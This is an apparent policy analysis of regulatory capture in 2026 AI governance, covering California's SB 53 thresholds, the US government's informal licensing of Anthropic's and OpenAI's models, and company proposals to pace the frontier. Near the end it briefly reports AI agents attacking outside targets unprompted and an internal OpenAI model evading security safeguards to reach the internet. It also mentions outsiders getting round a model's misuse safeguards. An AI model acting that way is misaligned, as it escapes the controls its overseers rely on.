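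A threshold can also discourage a small firm from growing. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 10% of its revenue before compliance costs. At $500 million in revenue, it is exempt and earns $50 million. If it grows slightly, it must spend $40 million on compliance, and its profit falls to about $10 million. It would need $900 million in revenue to earn $50 million again ($90 million less the $40 million for compliance). Trebbi and colleagues found that medium-sized firms spend the largest share of their wages on compliance, which suggests that this problem occurs in other industries. Legislators could reduce it by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

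Reliable estimates of what SB 53 costs are scarce, but $40 million a year is probably much too high for a law that mostly requires documents. A team of twenty specialists, at $500,000 each, would cost $10 million a year. The developer in the example would then need $600 million in revenue, not $900 million, to recover its old profit.

The largest developers may spend even less because, according to the legislature, they already published safety frameworks voluntarily. This supports a narrower version of the accusation against Anthropic, which is that SB 53 would cost the company little, since it had published such a framework since 2023, and would oblige its competitors to do the same. But those competitors were mainly OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and a few million dollars would hardly slow them down. The public also benefits if the law makes careless developers follow safety practices that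 others already follow.

### Small firms above the limit and large firms below it

Andrew Ng and other critics of compute thresholds argue that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a threshold that only the largest companies cross today will eventually apply to small firms. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million and the price halved every two years, the same run would cost $25 million after four years. Legislators added the $100 million minimum to SB 1047 for this reason. SB 53 relies on its revenue threshold instead, so a small firm that crosses the compute threshold has only the lighter duties.

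The opposite problem has turned out to be more serious. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed that Anthropic used much more computing power.

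SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic's figure already includes this later training, so counting it does not bring more of the company's models over the limit. A reply to the post noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the limit.

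Anthropic counts as a large frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds the limit. But its framework and reports need to cover only the models above the limit, so it could release a very capable model below the limit without publishing a report on it. If none of its models exceeded the limit, Anthropic would have no obligations under a law it had endorsed, however much revenue it had.

The count of operations is also uncertain. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's original training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, just below the limit. If the developer also used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to generate artificial training data with an older model, including them would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the limit. The text of SB 53 does not settle whether to include those operations. A large developer with good lawyers can use this sort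 of ambiguity to stay below a limit.

Anthropic now wants a lower threshold. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June 2026. He said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it trained its models more efficiently. If he is right, the proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to burden rivals. Outsiders can't easily check his claim because most developers keep their training compute secret.

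McCandlish also said that reliance on the compute limit had left a 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. A lower limit might not have changed that, because under SB 53 an incident generally counts as critical only if it causes injury, death or catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody could easily fall outside this definition, even if the model responsible far exceeded the limit.

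The limit goes out of date quickly, so it needs frequent updates. SB 1047 would have let a state agency redefine the covered models every year, with the approval of a new board. SB 53 instead requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered, which is hard when the limit is based on compute. An agency could change the limit faster than a legislature, but companies close to it would have a strong reason to lobby the agency.

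### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law target large AI companies instead of large models. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or planned to in the current one. Dean Ball later joined the White House's science office.

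Their main example comes from September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Many people had expected OpenAI's next leading model to be much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI instead released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small version outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's limit. These models also do better with more computing power to think about each answer, which a limit on training compute does not measure.

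Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as a powerful system. A rule for the whole company can cover all of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast it with medicines, which rarely become riskier after they leave the factory.

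They also reject the alternative of regulating a model once it shows a dangerous ability. A company that faced stricter rules whenever it found such an ability would have a reason not to look for one.

Spending is a better measure than revenue for a well-funded company with few customers, and companies change size more slowly than models change. A high spending threshold would also exempt small firms. Companies might split themselves up to stay below it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to recognise this as evasion, as they do in banking and labour law. Only five to ten American firms were at the frontier when they wrote, so an attempt would be easy to notice. SB 53 already partly addresses this by counting the revenue of related companies.

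The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the limit. An efficient developer that spent $900 million would be exempt no matter how powerful its models were. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, though they think the largest companies would still need rules of their own.

Their proposal makes it harder for incumbents to use regulation against small rivals, but it could make it easier for them to get the rules weakened. A rule that binds fewer than ten companies creates the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise well. Start-ups had a reason to pay attention to SB 1047 because it posed a broader threat to open-weight models. If a law clearly doesn't apply to them, they may stop paying attention, and the regulator will hear mostly from the companies it regulates.

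California is already considering rules that would also cover smaller companies. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the recommendations that followed, which include independent testing and baseline standards, set by the state, for all AI companies.

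State-set standards would correct a weakness of SB 53, which lets each large developer write the framework it must then follow. But applying them to every company could impose on small firms the fixed costs that the size thresholds were meant to spare them. California could avoid much of that burden by requiring only simple precautions of everyone and reserving expensive tests for models with dangerous abilities, but it would then need a way to identify those models without relying on their size.

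## US control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began deciding when leading AI developers could release their most powerful models, although Congress had passed no law requiring a licence. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner called this a "de facto" licensing system. Conner works for a liberal think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation gave much the same description in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

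### An order that ruled out licensing

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. If the model was covered, its developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and the government would help choose those partners.

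Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, noted that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without authority from an existing or new statute.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days instead of 30. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the White House pulled that draft at the last minute because technology executives opposed it and the president and his advisers also had concerns. This is the best evidence of capture by weakening in this episode, since the text changed in the executives' favor after they objected. But CSIS interpreted the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials worried about innovation, and nobody has shown that 90 days would have served the public better.

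### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, on 9 June, before the framework existed. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

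On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use them, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes.

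Anthropic and US officials also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government had overreacted. Officials thought Anthropic was not taking the problem seriously.

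The government's worries also began before Amazon's report. It had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reports that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

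Selected organisations regained access to Mythos in late June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Another developer could not tell from that phrase what it had to do to get a model approved.

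The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter imposing them was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for models people use over the internet. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, an export category for model weights would have come from a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration itself had rescinded in May 2025.

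### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Lee (2026) observed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that many people wondered whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Shortly after the takedown, The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cited a report that officials were unlikely to extend the restriction to other developers.

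Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. According to a journalist quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the government cleared the model for a broad launch.

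| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Method | Export controls backed by civil and criminal penalties | A request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody outside the government's permission, so Anthropic switched it off | A small group of partners known to the government |
| Length of the restriction | 19 days | 12 days until clearance |

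The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, but OpenAI's situation was also different. It had shown officials its plans and agreed to their request, while Anthropic had already launched Fable and declined to withdraw it. OpenAI had also just seen what happened when Anthropic declined. The restriction on GPT-5.6 is good evidence that hostility to Anthropic was not the government's only motive, though it does not show that the two companies were treated equally.

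### Whether companies used the government against a competitor

Anthropic was an incumbent, recently valued at $965 billion, when the government took its best models off the market overnight. The government then delayed the full release of OpenAI's. Both companies publicly objected, which makes it hard to believe that they had arranged the system for their own benefit. This is evidence against the simplest version of the capture objection, in which the largest developers get the rules they want.

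A more plausible charge is that some incumbents used the government against another. A company can raise a rival's costs with very little effort if a phone call gets the rival's product withdrawn. Amazon is an unlikely suspect, however, because it stood to lose from the takedown. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which trains and runs models on Amazon's chips. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. The other five companies matter more to this charge, because nobody has published their names or what they said. Their calls were useful warnings if they were banks or software firms afraid of being hacked, but would need much closer examination if they sold competing models.

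Airlines that opposed a newcomer at the Civil Aeronautics Board at least had to object in formal proceedings, where the newcomer could answer them. Anthropic was able to review what it believed was Amazon's report, but the government did not explain the security concern in any detail in its letter.

Political hostility is another possible explanation. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using them and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the takedown looked more like a continuation of this feud than an attempt to regulate frontier models. If so, it was an abuse of government power rather than regulatory capture, which requires influence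 from industry. Keeping companies at a distance from their regulator would not stop a president from punishing one of them.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the system but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

### What evidence would show favouritism

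Several kinds of evidence would help to show whether the government favoured some developers:

- Results from the classified test, which could reveal whether officials restricted one model while leaving an equally dangerous one on sale.
- Records of the calls about Fable, and of any similar calls about other models.
- The conditions that each developer accepted in return for approval.
- The dates on which each review began and ended.

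The closest thing to public evidence of unequal treatment is Anthropic's statement that OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market, could find the same flaws. But an administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. Both claims could be true, because the flaws in the demonstration may have been trivial while the same technique might have unlocked much more dangerous abilities in Fable. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the test results.

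Officials could also favour companies in which they have a financial interest. The Center for American Progress warned, without citing an actual case, that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's in which he or his family had invested. In September 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for records of the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a suspicion that the secrecy concealed corrupt dealings. That suspicion is a reason to examine the records but does not show what they contain.

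### A framework that only some companies have seen

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and said they did not plan to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of these discussions.

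Public information about the framework comes mostly from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and the company would have to limit its employees' access. That could hinder a developer that uses its newest model in its research. Several groups of officials would take part in each review, so a company with contacts across the government might find the process easier than one without them.

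The framework excludes open-weight models, which spares their developers the delay but could also hurt them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported fears that customers would prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved". European websites similarly favoured large vendors after the data protection law. Many companies with less advanced models will probably also fall outside the framework. The secrecy most harms challengers close to the frontier, which may not know whether their next model will need a review or how to prepare for one. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms that officials had not briefed might not volunteer for review at all.

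On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers warned that sharing it with only the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". Americans for Prosperity, which had opposed OpenAI's licensing proposal in 2023, signed alongside the Center for American Progress and the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some details, but wanted it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

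The government released 132 pages in response to Protect Democracy's request, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early November, the White House cyber office had withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, citing national security, according to Reed (2026) in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*.

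Some secrecy is reasonable. A hostile government could learn from the NSA's tests which abilities American officials fear most, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could design a model to fall just below it. But the order lets officials share assessments with developers, so the companies best able to exploit this information may be the most likely to have it. National security is a weaker reason to hide procedural details such as how long a review takes or how a company can appeal.

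### Published rules and private bargaining

Companies can shape a published rule by helping to write it. Philip Morris's lawyers drafted model tobacco bills, and California legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 after opponents complained. But researchers could compare versions of those texts and see who benefited. When officials decide case by case, a company can bargain over its own model without leaving a public text to compare.

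The bargain can also be worth much more than the cost of complying with a rule. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models at the same time, and each model would earn $20 million a day. If officials clear one after 5 days and the other after 30, the first company gets 25 extra days of sales, worth $500 million, and may also take customers from the second. If a rule made both wait 30 days, neither would benefit from having friendly officials.

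The government can also gain influence over companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an administration that can hold up a developer's revenue can extract concessions from it. Some might improve safety, but others could concern what a model may say about politics. A company might quietly accept such terms in exchange for a faster release, and the public would then have no way to tell whether the company or the government had captured the other.

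Discretion does allow officials to act faster. The government acted on Amazon's warning within about a day, while the FDA took an average of 507 days to decide on a tobacco product. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, a long public procedure could have ended too late. A law could allow a short emergency suspension and require officials to justify it afterwards. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

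By late June, some people in the industry had come to miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A company can challenge an arbitrary decision in court, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's label, but it may hesitate to sue officials whose approval it will need for its next model. One person familiar with the Fable decision told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House."

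## The 2026 calls by AI companies for binding limits

Between June and November 2026, while the US government was deciding on model releases case by case, some of the largest AI developers asked for much stricter rules. Anthropic wanted a law that would let officials block dangerous models, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, repeated the charge. He and other critics also suspected the companies of trying to form a cartel.

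### What the companies asked for

Anthropic proposed a federal law in June. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would have to test these models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and the automation of AI research. They would also have to publish the results and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review. The government could block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

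Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the plan in an essay with the same title, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared the plan to the FAA's testing of aircraft and asked for protection against political favouritism in decisions to block a model.

Anthropic went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators.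 Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

On 29 September the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described it as a promise to "self-police" and noted in early December that no new law or real enforcement had followed.

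In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord for recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators, but now wanted Congress to require them. Developers would also have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. After finishing a significantly more capable model, they would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. An agency could stop a company from training or releasing a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thought these powers came close to a licensing requirement for training.

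Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise the limit only after proving that their safeguards work. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. As Parekh pointed out, they named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. OpenAI was therefore asking more for an agreement among companies than for a binding rule.

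### Sacks's objection about fixed costs

Sacks left his job as White House AI adviser in March 2026 but still helped lead the president's council of science and technology advisers. On 30 November he called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly if a lab sells only one family of models. He said the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses were starting to use.

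The remark about a single model family matters because some costs might apply to each model instead of each company. Suppose an independent evaluation costs $3 million. A large developer that releases three models a year would pay $9 million. A firm that makes 200 custom versions of existing models for its clients would pay $600 million if every version needed its own evaluation, and that would probably put it out of business.

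Anthropic's thresholds would spare most such firms. The table applies them to five invented companies.

| Company | Is its model above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Is the company above the revenue or spending limit? | Would the rules apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20M in AI revenue that adapts another company's large open-weight model | Only if the original training counts | No | No |
| Start-up that trains its own large model and spends $300M a year on research | Yes | No | No |
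| Software company with $600M in AI revenue that adapts a large open-weight model | Only if the original training counts | Yes | Unclear |
| Laboratory with no revenue that trains a large model and spends $1.5B on research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology giant that trains a large model and publishes its weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The small firms in Sacks's example would be exempt no matter how a law counted computing power, because the rules would cover only companies that also exceed one of the two financial limits. His objection is stronger for the software company in the third row. Anthropic's summary of its proposal doesn't specify whether a company that adapts someone else's model counts as its developer. If it does, and each version needs a separate review, the company could face the $600 million bill. A law could avoid this by requiring a new review only when an adaptation uses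 a lot of extra computing power or makes the model more dangerous.

Sacks had made a more careful version of the argument on 17 October, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said that a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He thought that, as written, it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the bill kept the financial limits in Anthropic's June proposal, cheaper computing alone could not produce that result, but the industry's growth might. If AI revenue keeps rising quickly, a limit of $500 million in AI revenue will cover more companies each year unless Congress adjusts it.

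He also argued that 10²⁵ FLOP was about one-hundredth of the computing power used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP would answer that complaint, but a developer could then avoid the rules by training efficiently, however capable its models were.

Exempting small firms also creates a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

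### What would happen to open-weight developers

Large open-weight developers would face the same tests as everyone else but might find them harder to pass. In his June essay, Amodei asked for a power to block or reverse releases, but a release cannot be reversed once a company has published the model's weights. A cautious agency might therefore refuse an open release when it would have allowed a closed one.

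This part of the proposal would most clearly help Anthropic's business, since Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared such rules to letting makers of new drugs design an approval process too expensive for generic drugs. The comparison is imperfect. A generic drug copies one that has already passed safety tests, while an open-weight model can be more dangerous than a closed model with the same abilities, because its developer cannot monitor how people use it or cut off someone who misuses it.

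Small companies that build on free models could suffer even though the law exempted them, as many start-ups had feared under SB 1047. They might turn to Chinese open-weight models, and an American agency could not stop Chinese developers from training or publishing those. That would reduce both Anthropic's gain and the law's safety benefit.

Congress could limit the damage by requiring the agency to judge an open-weight model on the danger it adds beyond that of models already in circulation. Anthropic's response to such an amendment would be informative, because the amendment would remove a commercial advantage while still letting the agency block an unusually dangerous release.

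### Whether liability would be fairer to small firms

Sacks preferred to rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks told the companies in September to slow down if they wished. He said they should stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, because liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

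His concern was reasonable, since a company could use a government's approval as a defence in court. But Amodei opposed such a defence in November, writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He wanted both regulation and liability because he thought neither was enough alone.

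Liability has an advantage for small firms, because a company that harms nobody doesn't have to pay an evaluator or wait for permission. But it can also put them at a disadvantage. A business choosing an AI supplier may prefer one that could cover a large loss, much as European websites seemed to prefer vendors with good lawyers. A start-up might need expensive insurance to compete, and a single lawsuit could ruin it even if it won.

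Liability has the opposite weakness as a safety measure, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a $20 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that could pay the full $10 billion should buy the precaution. A company worth $500 million could lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million, and it would save money by taking the risk. Liability therefore gives the strongest incentives to companies that can pay, but even they could not pay for the worst disasters. Damage of $2 trillion, for example, would be about twice what investors thought Anthropic was worth in mid-2026.

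According to Constantin, the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so an injured person need not prove that the developer was careless. Amodei wrote that companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", which he described as the existing American approach. This would be easier on Anthropic than the European rule, and is better evidence of self-interest in its proposals than the size thresholds are.

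Much of the dispute is about how dangerous AI is. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". If the likely harms are moderate and easy to trace, courts can deal with them afterwards and the burden of an approval process may outweigh its benefits, but compensation would come too late if one failure could kill many thousands of people.

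### How a joint slowdown could protect the leaders

Sacks also said that companies should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In a cartel, competitors agree to raise prices or restrict what they produce. Exempting small firms does not address this accusation, because the largest companies can profit by restraining one another.

Suppose four leading developers each spend $5 billion to train a model, and competition forces each to replace it every four months. Each then spends $15 billion a year. If all four agree to release a new model only every eight months, each spends $7.5 billion a year. Their revenue might hardly fall, since customers would have no better model to switch to. A developer that slowed down alone would save the same $7.5 billion but lose customers to the other three.

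The safety argument for coordination is that a careful developer would lose ground to its competitors if it slowed down alone, so it wants an agreement that covers them all. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can fairly say this describes what a cartel offers its members, but anyone who sincerely believed that competition was making companies reckless would say the same thing.

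The design of a limit affects how much it resembles a cartel. According to Parekh, Amodei suggested two methods in September: a cap on the computing power used for research into more capable models, and a rule that blocks models whose abilities exceed their safeguards. By November he preferred the second. A shared cap on computing would work much like a production quota, since it would cut every participating company's spending at once. The second method would preserve more competition, because a developer that solved its safety problems could move ahead of the others. It might still favour companies with large safety teams, which could produce the required evidence sooner.

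The waiting period could help or hurt the leader, depending on which models it covers. Suppose one developer is 120 days ahead of another, and the law sets a wait of 75 days. If both have to wait after each new model, the gap stays at about 120 days. If the wait is triggered only by a model that advances the industry's frontier, only the leader has to wait, and the gap could shrink to as little as 45 days. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of this second kind for its own models.

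Foreign competitors would also limit how long a slowdown could stay profitable. In an earlier post, Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers did not join, a long pause would let them catch up.

### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

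*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources as ways frontier developers could cooperate on safety, and argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even useful cooperation. Agreeing to slow down is legally riskier because it directly restricts how fast competing products improve. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) warned that the law might prevent a coordinated pause.

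Amodei wrote in his September essay that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and that government mediation would help. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI products filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and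 the other executives' replies were the acceptance. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The subscribers treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were breaking the law, but this is weak evidence because a company that wanted to obey the law would also ask for one. Lehane's confirmation that the companies were already working together is stronger evidence. However, they may have been discussing how to test models, and the subscribers, as plaintiffs, need to show an agreement about the pace of development. It could also be hard to show that development slowed. VandeHei and Allen wrote in December that models were growing more powerful by the day, and Google DeepMind had just credited AI-assisted research for a large improvement in its Gemini models.

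Regulators could make some cooperation less risky without a new antitrust exemption. An article in Lawfare suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise, in published guidance, to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would protect companies that share test results but would not let them agree on when to release their products.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also proposed a way to organise safety talks in the meantime.

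A law requiring every frontier developer to wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying Congress instead of a private agreement. The law could affect customers in much the same way as such an agreement, but public officials would set the length of the wait, and Congress could end it even if the companies wanted it to continue.

### Critics who want regulation on other terms

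Some critics of the companies want more government control. Dave Karpf, who has written for years about technology executives' manifestos, granted that Amodei was sincere. But he argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that all of the September proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them when they got in its way. He thought the government should make and enforce the rules, and he cited a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already do much more.

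Karpf was especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors only because the law requires it. This is a good objection to a voluntary scheme, and the November essay partly answers it by asking Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, though that leaves open who would pay them. Karpf's broader claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself fits the September essay better than the June proposal, which would have let the government block a model.

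He also observed that the government would require tests and audits that Anthropic already carried out, much as SB 53 did with safety frameworks. Karpf's argument is more useful as a warning about who drafts the law than as evidence against any particular requirement, since even a sincere company may overlook or understate the problems its proposals would cause for others.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports stricter AI regulation, agreed with Amodei about liability and state laws but considered Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law modelled on the company's practices would be too weak, even if it cost smaller competitors nothing.

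### What the companies gave up

Both companies have accepted delays. Anthropic postponed starting to train its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

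Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Any prudent company might have stopped to fix that. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of its motives, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

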